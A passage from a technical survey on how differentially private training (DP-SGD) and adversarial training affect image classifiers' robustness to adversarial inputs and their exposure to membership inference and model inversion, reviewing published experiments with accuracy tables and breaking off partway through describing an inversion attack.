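There is better evidence that tolerance of weight noise helps private training. *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds this tolerance into a network before it sees any private data. Each step of pre-training on public images finds the small weight change that most harms the network's performance on a batch of 5,000 images. The step then computes a gradient at the altered weights on a separate batch of 50, updates the weights, and undoes the harmful change. Using a large batch to find the harmful change makes the estimate of its direction more accurate.

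Wang and colleagues pre-trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on three other image datasets. The table gives the average accuracy across the three.

| Pre-training | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 56.1% |
| Standard | 56.8% | 72.9% |
| Existing method for tolerance of weight changes | 59.6% | 76.3% |
| DPAdapter | 61.4% | 77.1% |

Most of the gain over standard pre-training comes from the existing method, which uses a single batch for both steps. As Wang and colleagues increased the size of the weight changes in pre-training, tolerance and private accuracy rose and later fell together. They also prove an upper bound on the loss after DP-SGD that is lower when the network's output is less sensitive to its weights.

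These results concern ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy after adding Gaussian noise to every weight, and they do not attack any inputs. Their experiments also reverse the order in the argument about DP-SGD, since the tolerance comes from public pre-training, before any privacy noise is added.

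## Attacks on classifiers trained with DP-SGD

Theory doesn't settle whether DP-SGD makes a network easier or harder to fool, so researchers have trained networks with and without it and attacked both. Three studies published between 2020 and 2022 seem to disagree. Tursynbek et al. and Boenisch et al. found private networks less robust under most settings, while Bu and Zhang trained some that were more robust than non-private ones. Much of the disagreement comes from settings that don't affect the privacy budget.

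### The first comparison

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST twice, once with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and once with DP-SGD at σ = 1.3 and C = 1. They give the private network's privacy budget as below ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The table shows each network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack within an ℓ∞ radius r.

| Training | No attack | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
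|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 80.4% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| DP-SGD | 96.5% | 60.9% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

At r = 0.1, the accuracy gap between the networks grows from less than 3 percentage points to nearly 20. The private network's lower starting accuracy explains little of this. Of the digits each network classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary one still got about 81% right and the private one 63%. At r = 0.3 both networks fail almost completely, so the results in that column don't show which is more robust.

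The researchers also estimated how far each test digit lies from the nearest decision boundary, by dividing the margin between two classes by the margin's gradient. The average ℓ₂ distance was 1.97 for the ordinary network and 1.65 for the private one. They then plotted each network's boundaries around a test digit on a flat slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing straight at the boundary and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The private network's boundaries look more curved. A slice shows only two of 784 dimensions, so they also measured, at 100 random test digits, how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The largest curvature was about 100 times higher in the private network.

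The private network was fragile even without an attacker. On MNIST-C, a set of digits altered by fog, blur, rotation and similar effects, accuracy averaged 91% for the ordinary network and 75% for the private one. The largest losses came from a few effects. On brightened digits, the ordinary network was 97% accurate and the private one 28%, while on several kinds of random noise the two differed by 3 points or less.

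For CIFAR-10, the researchers reused convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only the later layers. Accuracy on unmodified images was 81.3% without privacy and 70.1% with it. They considered this gap too large for a meaningful comparison of accuracy under attack, so they compared distances to the decision boundary instead and found them about 11% shorter in the private network. These distances need some caution because the reported averages for the non-private network are 0.268 in ℓ∞ and 0.178 in ℓ₂, and the ℓ∞ distance to a boundary can never exceed the ℓ₂ distance.

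On MNIST, raising σ or C generally lowered accuracy under FGSM. But with C = 3, accuracy stopped falling as the attack radius grew, and with larger values of C it levelled off at a higher level. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that privacy and robustness can improve together, and suggested that gradient noise helps training escape poor solutions.

Such a plateau is suspect because, when pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. The network must then give every image the same label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. If measured accuracy levels off well above 11% and stays there up to r = 0.5, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

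### Gradient masking

A network shows gradient masking when its gradients give an attack no useful direction, even though small changes to the input would still make it misclassify. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail and the network looks robust. Extreme confidence is one cause, because the gradient of the loss is zero once the probability of the correct class rounds to 1.

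Boenisch and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. One is that an attack with many steps succeeds no more often than one with a single step. Another is that adding steps or enlarging the radius never brings the attack's success rate to 100%. A third is that an attack that uses the network's gradients does no better than one that doesn't.

To check for it, they trained two kinds of network on MNIST, a version of LeNet and a custom convolutional network, with σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10. They tested each network on 1,000 digits it classified correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy do not affect the results. Besides PGD, they used two attacks that fail in different ways.

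The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest ℓ₂ change that alters the label. It minimises the squared length of the change plus a penalty that applies while the original class still has the highest score. The attack still needs gradients, but it computes the penalty from the network's scores rather than its probabilities, so the penalty's gradient does not vanish just because a probability rounds to 1.

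The boundary attack uses only the predicted label and computes no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, staying on the misclassified side of the decision boundary.

PGD's success rate against the custom networks trained with C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3 stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. These networks were nevertheless among the easiest to fool. Within an ℓ₂ radius of 1, the boundary attack fooled them on 98% and 94% of digits, compared with 19% for the ordinary custom network.

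The researchers then looked for settings that produce masking while keeping ordinary accuracy fairly high. The table shows the custom network's results under three of these settings.

| Training | ℓ₂ change needed by Carlini-Wagner | Success of boundary attack within ℓ₂ radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| σ = 2, C = 5, 50 epochs | 1.34 | 95.3% |
| σ = 2, C = 6, 40 epochs | 1.64 | 80.7% |
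| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7% |

All three private networks look more robust than the ordinary one against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but they are far less robust against the boundary attack. Most of the private networks' gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were extremely large. For the last network, some of the Carlini-Wagner images were completely black because the attack had erased the digit.

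The rise from 19% to 95% is in the success rate of altered digits. Cresswell incorrectly cites it as an increase in the success of membership inference under DP-SGD. Boenisch and colleagues did not run any membership attack, so their figures provide no evidence that DP-SGD makes training records easier to identify.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

An attacker can also get around masking by creating adversarial examples on one network and using them against another. Boenisch and colleagues found that the custom networks on which PGD had stalled were the most vulnerable to these transferred examples. Examples made on ordinary networks fooled private ones more often than the reverse. Examples also tended to transfer better among private networks than between private and ordinary ones, at least when the source network had a small clipping norm. PGD altered connected regions of the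 digit when it attacked an ordinary network, but its changes looked more like random noise when it attacked the more private networks.

Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022), in *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, tested transfer attacks on larger networks, using CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They trained private networks at privacy budgets of ε = 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0 and used a perturbation radius of 8/255. Under these attacks, private networks were generally within 2 percentage points of ordinary ones at every budget.

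The average combines results that depend strongly on which network the attacker used to make the examples. In some cases, examples made on a private network fooled another private network of the same architecture almost every time. When the examples came from an ordinary network, a private target kept 30% accuracy, while an ordinary target kept 5%. A hospital that publishes a private network might therefore give attackers a good tool for fooling other hospitals' private networks. Usynin and colleagues raise this concern, but they also say that differences in the networks' accuracy on unaltered inputs make it hard to isolate the causes of their results.

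### Separating the noise from the clipping

The noise has standard deviation σC, so raising C increases the noise without changing the privacy budget. The next table sorts the Carlini-Wagner results of Boenisch and colleagues by σC. A smaller result means the network is easier to fool. Training without clipping or noise gave 1.21 for LeNet and 1.20 for the custom network.

| σC | σ | C | LeNet | Custom network |
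|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 3.9 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 6.5 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The four networks with σ = 1.3 in each column have identical privacy budgets, but in the custom architecture, raising C from 1 to 10 reduces the change an attacker needs from 1.37 to 0.45. A more private network can also be more robust. The custom network with σ = 3 and C = 1 is more private than the one with σ = 1.3 and C = 10, and fooling it takes a change nearly three times as large.

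Without noise, changing the clipping norm C from 1 to 10 hardly affects the results in either architecture, so the fall in robustness seems to come from the absolute amount of noise. With a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 250 and 12,000 steps, noise alone would shift a typical weight by about 0.03 at σC = 1.3 and by about 0.28 at σC = 13, if the gradients did nothing to correct it. In the earlier linear example, random components of this kind turned the weights away from the useful direction.

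The custom network is an exception in the last row, where it appears to become more robust as σC rises from 20 to 30. PGD stalled on this network, and the boundary attack fooled it on 94% of digits, so masking probably explains the higher figure.

Tursynbek and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of clipping by keeping the noise at a fixed size and changing only the clipping norm C. Networks with a smaller C were less robust. This result is as consistent with damage from noise as with damage from clipping, because reducing C also shrinks the useful part of each step while the noise stays the same. Reducing C also lowers ε, because the ratio of noise to clipping norm rises.

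At C = 1, whether private networks look more or less robust than ordinary ones depends on the radius. Within an ℓ₂ radius of 1, the boundary attack fooled the ordinary custom network on 19% of digits and the private ones on 22% to 26%. Within a radius of 2, it fooled the ordinary network on 83% of digits and the private ones on 71% to 74%. LeNet shows the same reversal. So these private networks had more digits very close to a decision boundary, but also more digits that the attack could not move across one even with a fairly large change.

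### Equal privacy and unequal robustness on CIFAR-10

Bu and Zhang found an even larger effect of training settings. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, kept its features fixed, and used DP-SGD to train a single linear layer on top to classify CIFAR-10 images.

One experiment rescaled every record's gradient to length 1, so the learning rate alone set the size of each step. All the private networks in the table have a privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

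| Learning rate | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 84.4% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 75.5% | 81.0% | 78.9% | 58.3% | 27.0% |

Raising the learning rate from 1/16 to 1/2 increases ordinary accuracy by less than one point but reduces robust accuracy by more than 50 points. A developer who chose by ordinary accuracy alone would pick the least robust network in the table.

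Non-private networks showed a similar pattern. As their learning rate rose from 1/16 to 2, ordinary accuracy stayed near 94% while robust accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. Large learning rates can evidently make a network less robust even without privacy noise. However, the private and non-private learning rates are not directly comparable, because the non-private runs did not rescale gradients.

For their main comparison, Bu and Zhang used two sets of training settings, one from Tramèr and Boneh, who had aimed for high ordinary accuracy, and one from a search for the highest robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Here are the results at 4/255.

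| Settings chosen for | Measure | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | No attack | 89.69% | 90.91% | 91.22% | 94.29% |
| Robust accuracy | Under attack | 68.85% | 70.21% | 71.08% | 53.56% |
| Ordinary accuracy | No attack | 92.87% | 93.41% | 93.64% | 94.55% |
| Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | 0.16% | 9.69% | 28.09% | 15.99% |

At ε = 2, robust accuracy is either 68.85% or 0.16%, depending on the clipping norm C and the learning rate η. The fragile network used the accuracy settings, η = 4 and C = 0.1, which give a step size ηC of 0.4. The paper lists two conflicting settings for the robust network. One, η = 0.0625 with C = 0.25, gives ηC = 1/64, which matches the best learning rate in the previous table. The other gives ηC = 1/4, where the same table shows much lower robustness. If the first is correct, the fragile network took steps about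 26 times larger than the robust one.

In these private networks, robustness rises with ε, slightly under the robust settings and sharply under the accuracy settings. If privacy itself protected against adversarial examples, robustness should fall as ε rises, because a larger ε means a weaker privacy guarantee. The accuracy settings keep η and C fixed, so a larger ε there means only less noise, and the improvement agrees with what the MNIST experiments suggest about noise.

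The tuned private network's lead of 15 points over the tuned non-private one is harder to interpret. The search used a radius of 2/255, where the two networks were almost equal, at 81.1% and 79.8%. Private networks also had two tunable settings, C and η, while non-private networks had only η. The non-private runs in the learning-rate experiment all had ordinary accuracy above 93%, so they do not show how robust a non-private network would be if it lost as much accuracy as the private one did.

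Bu and Zhang partly address this last point by recording ordinary and robust accuracy throughout training at ε = 8. At every recorded stage of training, each non-private network did worse than some private network on at least one of the two measures. But none of the main comparisons includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with clipping and no noise, so clipping or gentler training could explain the advantage even if the privacy guarantee contributes nothing.

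Gradient masking seems an unlikely explanation. The private network's accuracy under PGD keeps falling as the radius grows, to 40% at 8/255 and 1% at 16/255. FGSM is slightly less effective than PGD, as expected. The researchers also ran one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD, which gave the same accuracy, 68.85%. They did not report a boundary or transfer attack.

### Networks with every layer trained privately

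Training only one linear layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so privacy noise cannot disturb the features that layer uses. Bu and Zhang also trained whole networks on several datasets, with settings they had not tuned for robustness. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark with pictures of clothing. For CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, they took two networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a ResNet with 11 million weights and a vision transformer with 6 million, and trained them to tell whether a person is smiling. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD.

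| Network and radius | Non-private | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 82.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 64.5% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| CelebA ResNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| CelebA transformer, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| CelebA ResNet, ℓ₂ 0.25 | 66.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% |

The Fashion-MNIST result shows that a private network can be more robust than a non-private one even when DP-SGD trains every layer. Without an attack, the non-private network was 90% accurate and the private one, at ε = 2, was 86% accurate, but the non-private network lost more accuracy under attack. A stronger version of PGD widened the difference, reducing the non-private network to 53% and the private one to 67%.

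On CelebA, an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 reduces accuracy to almost zero, with or without privacy. The task is to decide whether a face is smiling, so an accuracy of 1% means that the attacker can reverse nearly every answer. Bu and Zhang describe the private CelebA networks as nearly as robust as the others, if not more so, but similar scores are weak evidence about the effect of privacy when every network fails. The ℓ₂ attack is more informative because the networks don't all fail. Under that attack, the non-private ResNet still correctly classifies 73% of the images it got right before, compared with 59% for the private ResNet at ε = 2.

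The contrast between CIFAR-10 and CelebA can't be attributed to the number of trained layers alone, because the images and the optimiser also differed. The CelebA runs used a private version of RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each weight. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods (2023)* compares optimisers in non-private training and finds a smaller upper bound on input sensitivity for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent than for those trained with RMSprop or Adam. Some of the fragility on CelebA may therefore come from the optimiser.

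More recent results leave the same uncertainty. At a radius of 4/255, the CIFAR-10 networks in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* kept 3% accuracy, while Bu and Zhang obtained 69% with pre-trained features. However, the two experiments differ in architecture, starting weights and tuning.

### What the experiments say about the three questions

On CIFAR-10, two networks with ε = 2 had robust accuracies of 68.85% and 0.16% at the same radius. Any robust accuracy guaranteed by this budget could therefore be no higher than 0.16%, which would be useless to the hospital. The definitions already implied that a privacy budget doesn't guarantee robustness, but the sine rule was an artificial example. These networks came from standard training with plausible settings, and both classified about 90% of images correctly without an attack.

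Whether private networks are usually less robust depends on how developers choose their settings. Most developers tune for ordinary accuracy, as Bu and Zhang did in an appendix, where they searched for the most accurate CIFAR-10 network at each privacy budget. The private networks were clearly less robust than the non-private one to ℓ∞ attacks, but not to ℓ₂ attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.0% without privacy, and 1.6%, 5.3% and 4.3% at ε = 2, 4 and 8. For the same networks at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, it was 31% without privacy and between 28% and 36% with it.

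Together with the MNIST experiments, this suggests that private training often makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial inputs when the developer ignores robustness, especially if σC or the learning rate is large. The Fashion-MNIST result is a clear exception. The evidence covers only image classifiers, most of them small, and many of the comparisons change several training settings at once.

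The tuned CIFAR-10 network is an encouraging example of a network that is both private and robust at a small perturbation radius. With ε = 2 and no adversarial training, it reaches 90% ordinary accuracy and 69% robust accuracy at 4/255. However, it relies on features learned from public photographs, and its privacy budget does not cover the hyperparameter search.

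## Whether robust training exposes who was in the data

Bu and Zhang obtained their private and robust CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, which is still one of the most effective ways to make a network robust. Adversarial training fits the network to small variations of each training record as well as the record itself. If this makes the network depend more on individual records, a hospital that uses it to protect diagnoses from tampering could make it easier to find out that a particular person was a patient.

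### Membership attacks on six defences

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks against networks trained with six defences. Three are forms of adversarial training: the standard version with PGD, one that replaces the fixed perturbation radius with a penalty on distance, and one that penalises differences between the outputs on original and altered inputs. The other three reduce a proven upper bound on the loss within the radius.

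The basic attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues also designed an attack for robust networks. It alters the record with PGD, then applies a threshold to the network's confidence in the correct label for the altered record. They gave members and non-members equal weight, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose the threshold that worked best on each network, which favours the attacker.

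The table compares ordinary training with standard adversarial training. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset and training | Robust accuracy, training records | Robust accuracy, test records | Membership accuracy, original input | Membership accuracy, altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
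| Yale Face, ordinary | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Yale Face, adversarial | 99.0% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 96.9% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training made membership in the training data easier to infer on all three datasets, most of all on CIFAR-10, and also on a network that recognises activities such as walking from smartphone sensors, where the best attack improved from 55% to 60%. PixelDP, which applies the privacy inequality to pixels rather than training records, did not prevent the leak either. The basic attack was right 64% of the time on a PixelDP network and 56% on an ordinary one.

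### How robust overfitting reveals membership

Adversarial training tries to make a model give the right label to every input within the radius of each training record. Song and colleagues compare this to adding "virtual training points" around every record. A large enough network can fit nearly all of these points, but it is only partly as robust on new inputs. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 96% of training images under PGD attack, compared with 47% of test images. An attacker can use such a gap to infer whether a record was in the training data.

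This robust generalisation gap accounts for almost all of the leak on two of the datasets. If an attacker guesses "member" whenever the CIFAR-10 network resists PGD on an example, the guess is right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, or 74.7% on average. The tuned threshold did only one point better. On Fashion-MNIST the same calculation gives 64.4%, compared with a measured 64.5%. On Yale Face it gives 60.7%, compared with a measured 68.8%, so the attack there must also be using differences in confidence.

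Song and colleagues tested whether single records have more influence on robust networks by removing ten CIFAR-10 images from the training set, one per class, and retraining. They repeated this six times and recorded how much the network's confidence changed on each of the 60 removed images. The changes were larger with adversarial training. But each retraining removed ten images at once and introduced new randomness, so the test only roughly measures the influence of a single record.

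The leak also grew when adversarial training covered more images or used larger perturbations. Song and colleagues found that the basic attack was right 57% of the time when none of the CIFAR-10 training images were trained on adversarially, 67% when half were, 71% when three quarters were and 75% when all were. Raising the perturbation radius from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the attack's accuracy from 64% to 75%.

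Robust training did not increase the leak when the network failed to fit its training data closely. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with the three defences based on proven bounds scored below 90% on unaltered training images, and no attack on them was right more than 53% of the time, compared with 57% for the ordinary network. In another experiment, Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs on original and altered images statistically similar. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised robust accuracy on test images from 68% to 79% and reduced the best attack's accuracy from 64% to 51%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by four points. The resulting network was more robust than the ordinary one and less exposed to these attacks.

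### When robust training leaks less

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) analyses a model simple enough to show when robust training leaks more about who was in the training data. Suppose the hospital describes each mole with d numbers. Each number has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, centred at μ for malignant moles and −μ for benign ones. A linear classifier gives each number a weight between −1 and 1, and its loss is minus the score for the correct class.

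For each of the d numbers, let m be its average over the n training records after reversing the sign for benign moles. Ordinary training sets that number's weight to 1 if m is positive and −1 if m is negative. An ℓ∞ attack of size r can lower the score by r times the absolute value of each weight, so under robust training a nonzero weight reduces the loss only if m is above r or below −r.

Hayes measures the leak by the loss gap, which is the expected loss on fresh records minus the expected loss on training records. With K = dτ/√(2πn), the gaps are

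ordinary training: K · 2e^(−nμ²/2τ²)

robust training: K · (e^(−n(μ−r)²/2τ²) + e^(−n(μ+r)²/2τ²)).

These formulas differ slightly from the published ones. When m lies between −r and r, the published formulas give a weight the opposite sign, although a weight of zero has a lower loss under attack. Both versions give the same result for whether ordinary or robust training has the larger gap.

The table shows Hayes's example with d = 100 and μ = τ = 1. For scale, a classifier whose weights are all 1 has an average score of 100.

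| Training records | Gap, ordinary | Gap, robust at r = 0.5 | Gap, robust at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 0.003 |

A training record can change a weight only if m is close to a cut-off. In ordinary training the cut-off is 0, a full unit from the true value of 1. In robust training at r = 0.5, one of the cut-offs is only half a unit away, so individual records decide more of the weights. With more data m settles near 1 and both gaps shrink, but the robust gap shrinks more slowly. Hayes proves that for any r below μ, robust training has the larger gap once n exceeds

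τ²/(2μr) · log((μ + r)/(μ − r)),

which is 1.1 records here.

At r = 2μ robust training has the smaller gap for every n, but it doesn't produce a useful robust classifier. An attacker with that radius can turn a typical malignant mole into a typical benign one, and with plenty of data robust training sets nearly every weight to zero. Hayes acknowledges that such large changes should alter the correct label, but says the analysis covers only privacy and ordinary accuracy.

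Robust training can also leak less at smaller radii if there are few records relative to the spread of the data. With τ = 10 and r = 0.5, its gap is smaller than that of ordinary training below about 104 records, but by at most about 3%. At 400 records, its gap is more than twice that of ordinary training.

Hayes found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks trained at r = 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, robust networks were no easier to attack than ordinary ones, and in some cases harder. As the training set grew, the attack's accuracy fell faster for ordinary networks, which left the robust ones more exposed. The result for small training sets has little practical importance, since 500 images are only 1% of the full training set.

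### Why average accuracy was the wrong measure

These early results are based on attacks' average accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain the problem with this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy.

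A real example is the attack that guesses "member" when a record's loss is low, which is equivalent to Song and colleagues' basic attack. Against a CIFAR-10 network, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Its average accuracy came from recognising non-members by their high loss.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that an attack identifies, at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged. They also introduce the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each record by its own standard:

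1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target network, on random samples of similar data. Include the record in about half of them.
2. Convert each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly Gaussian across models.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. Query the target network, and divide the likelihood of its answer under the first Gaussian by its likelihood under the second. Guess "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

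Suppose Anna's mole is unusual. Models trained on it give it converted scores that average 4, models not trained on it give it scores that average 0, and both standard deviations are 1. If the hospital's network is 95% confident, its converted score is 2.9 and the likelihood ratio is about 44, which is strong evidence that Anna was a patient. For a typical mole, the two averages might be 6 and 5. A confidence of 99.5% then gives a ratio of only 0.8, which is slight evidence against membership. An attacker who used the same confidence threshold for both moles would rank the typical one as the likelier member. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* likewise reports that setting a separate threshold for each record makes membership inference much stronger.

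Hayes used a single threshold because separate thresholds changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. That comparison could easily miss the effect on the most exposed records. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* that, on CIFAR-100, a confidence threshold was right 76% of the time and LiRA 80%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold identified 0.08% of members and LiRA 26%.

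### LiRA against adversarially trained networks

Li and colleagues then used LiRA to re-examine adversarial training. For each method, they trained 128 networks, each on about half of 60,000 images. They attacked ten of these networks, using the other 127 as shadow models for each attack. The methods include TRADES, the defence that penalises differences between outputs, and AWP, which also trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its weights. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

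| Training | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, members identified | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, members identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The stronger attack confirms that adversarial training exposes more training-set members than ordinary training. But more robust models do not always leak more. AWP is more robust than standard adversarial training on both datasets and leaks much less. On CIFAR-10, AWP leaks more than ordinary training, but the difference is smaller than the variation among networks trained with AWP.

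The additional exposure mainly affects records that ordinary training had protected fairly well. Li and colleagues plotted shadow-model scores for three CIFAR-100 images. Adversarial training moved the two Gaussians farther apart for an easily classified raccoon. For an unusual camel, they were already well separated and changed little. At the hospital, patients with typical moles might lose the most privacy.

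More recent work also uses LiRA on robust networks, including *DeMem* (2024), which proposes a training method intended to reduce the leak.

### How far to trust LiRA's accusations

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests exaggerated LiRA's reliability. Many of those tests attacked overfitted networks and set the threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker would not have. They also assumed that half of the people tested were members.

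When members make up a smaller share of the people tested, more of an attack's accusations are false. If an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data, a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 99 people. An attack that also identifies 100 members is right about half the time it flags someone, and one that identifies ten is right about 9% of the time. The table gives this precision for CIFAR-10 when 1% of those tested are members, with thresholds set on shadow models for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Regularised training here means dropout, stronger weight penalties and more varied image alterations.

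| Training | Test accuracy | Members identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 93.6% | 10.2% | 51% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 2.8% | 22% |
| Regularised and pre-trained on ImageNet | 97.0% | 0.6% | 5% |

A stricter threshold, aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, raised precision to 95% for the original set-up but only to 67% and 49% for the other two. Thresholds from shadow models transferred poorly to the regularised networks, whose actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%. Across 12 CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 records at least once but only 367 every time. Its ranking of records by vulnerability varied less between runs.

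*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that combining several data-augmentation techniques improves accuracy and privacy, even when the attacker knows how the network was trained.

In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, the ratio of test loss to training loss was the best predictor of LiRA's success. In the original CIFAR-10 set-up, accuracy was only six points lower on test images than on training images, but the average loss was 71 times higher. Regularisation reduced the ratio to 1.9. Two networks can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how confident they are on training records, which may explain why Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.22 on CIFAR-10, between LiRA's success and the gap between training and test accuracy.

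Jebreel and Sánchez did not test adversarially trained networks, but those in the earlier studies fitted their training data much better than new data, like the overfitted networks on which LiRA remained precise. If 1% of the people tested were members and the attacker's false-positive rate was exactly 0.1%, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results would imply a precision of 45% for ordinary training, 71% for standard adversarial training and 52% for AWP.

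The early finding that adversarial training leaks more than ordinary training therefore still holds, but how much more may depend heavily on regularisation. The ordinary networks that Song and Li used for comparison on CIFAR-10 also fitted every training image. Neither study shows whether a carefully regularised robust network would leak more than an equally well regularised ordinary one.

### A private network with the same robustness

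*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of security risks, still presents the 2019 result as a broad trade-off between robustness and privacy. The evidence supports a narrower claim about particular ways of training. This evidence also concerns only membership, whereas *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* examines how robustness affects model inversion.

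These experiments measured only what particular attacks extracted from networks that had no differential privacy guarantee for their training records. The results therefore cannot show whether such a guarantee limits a network's sensitivity to changes in its input.

Bu and Zhang's private network shows that a robust network need not leak this much. By the privacy inequality, at ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability that a membership attack identifies a given member is at most e² × 0.1% + δ, or about 0.74%. LiRA identified 23.8% of members after standard adversarial training. The two networks were about equally robust to PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with accuracies of 40% and 39%, although only the private one had the advantage of pre-training on public data.

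## Reconstruction of training data and reliance on robust features

Robust training might reveal a class's recognisable features, as well as which examples were in the training set. Several studies report that model inversion, which reconstructs those features, also works better on networks that resist adversarial examples.

### How inversion reconstructs a face

The simplest inversion attack starts from a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the network's score for a chosen class. It works like PGD with no limit on the radius. On deep networks it often produces patterns that score highly but look like nothing in particular, so newer attacks search only among realistic images. The Plug-and-Play Attack, a common benchmark, assumes that the attacker has the weights of a face recogniser:

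1. Take an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face G(z). The generator has learned from public photographs of other people.
2. Sample many lists z and keep the most promising starting points for the target person.
3. Compute how the recogniser's loss for that person changes with each pixel of G(z), pass this gradient back through the generator, and adjust z. Repeat about 50 times.
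4. Keep the faces that the recogniser most reliably assigns to the target.
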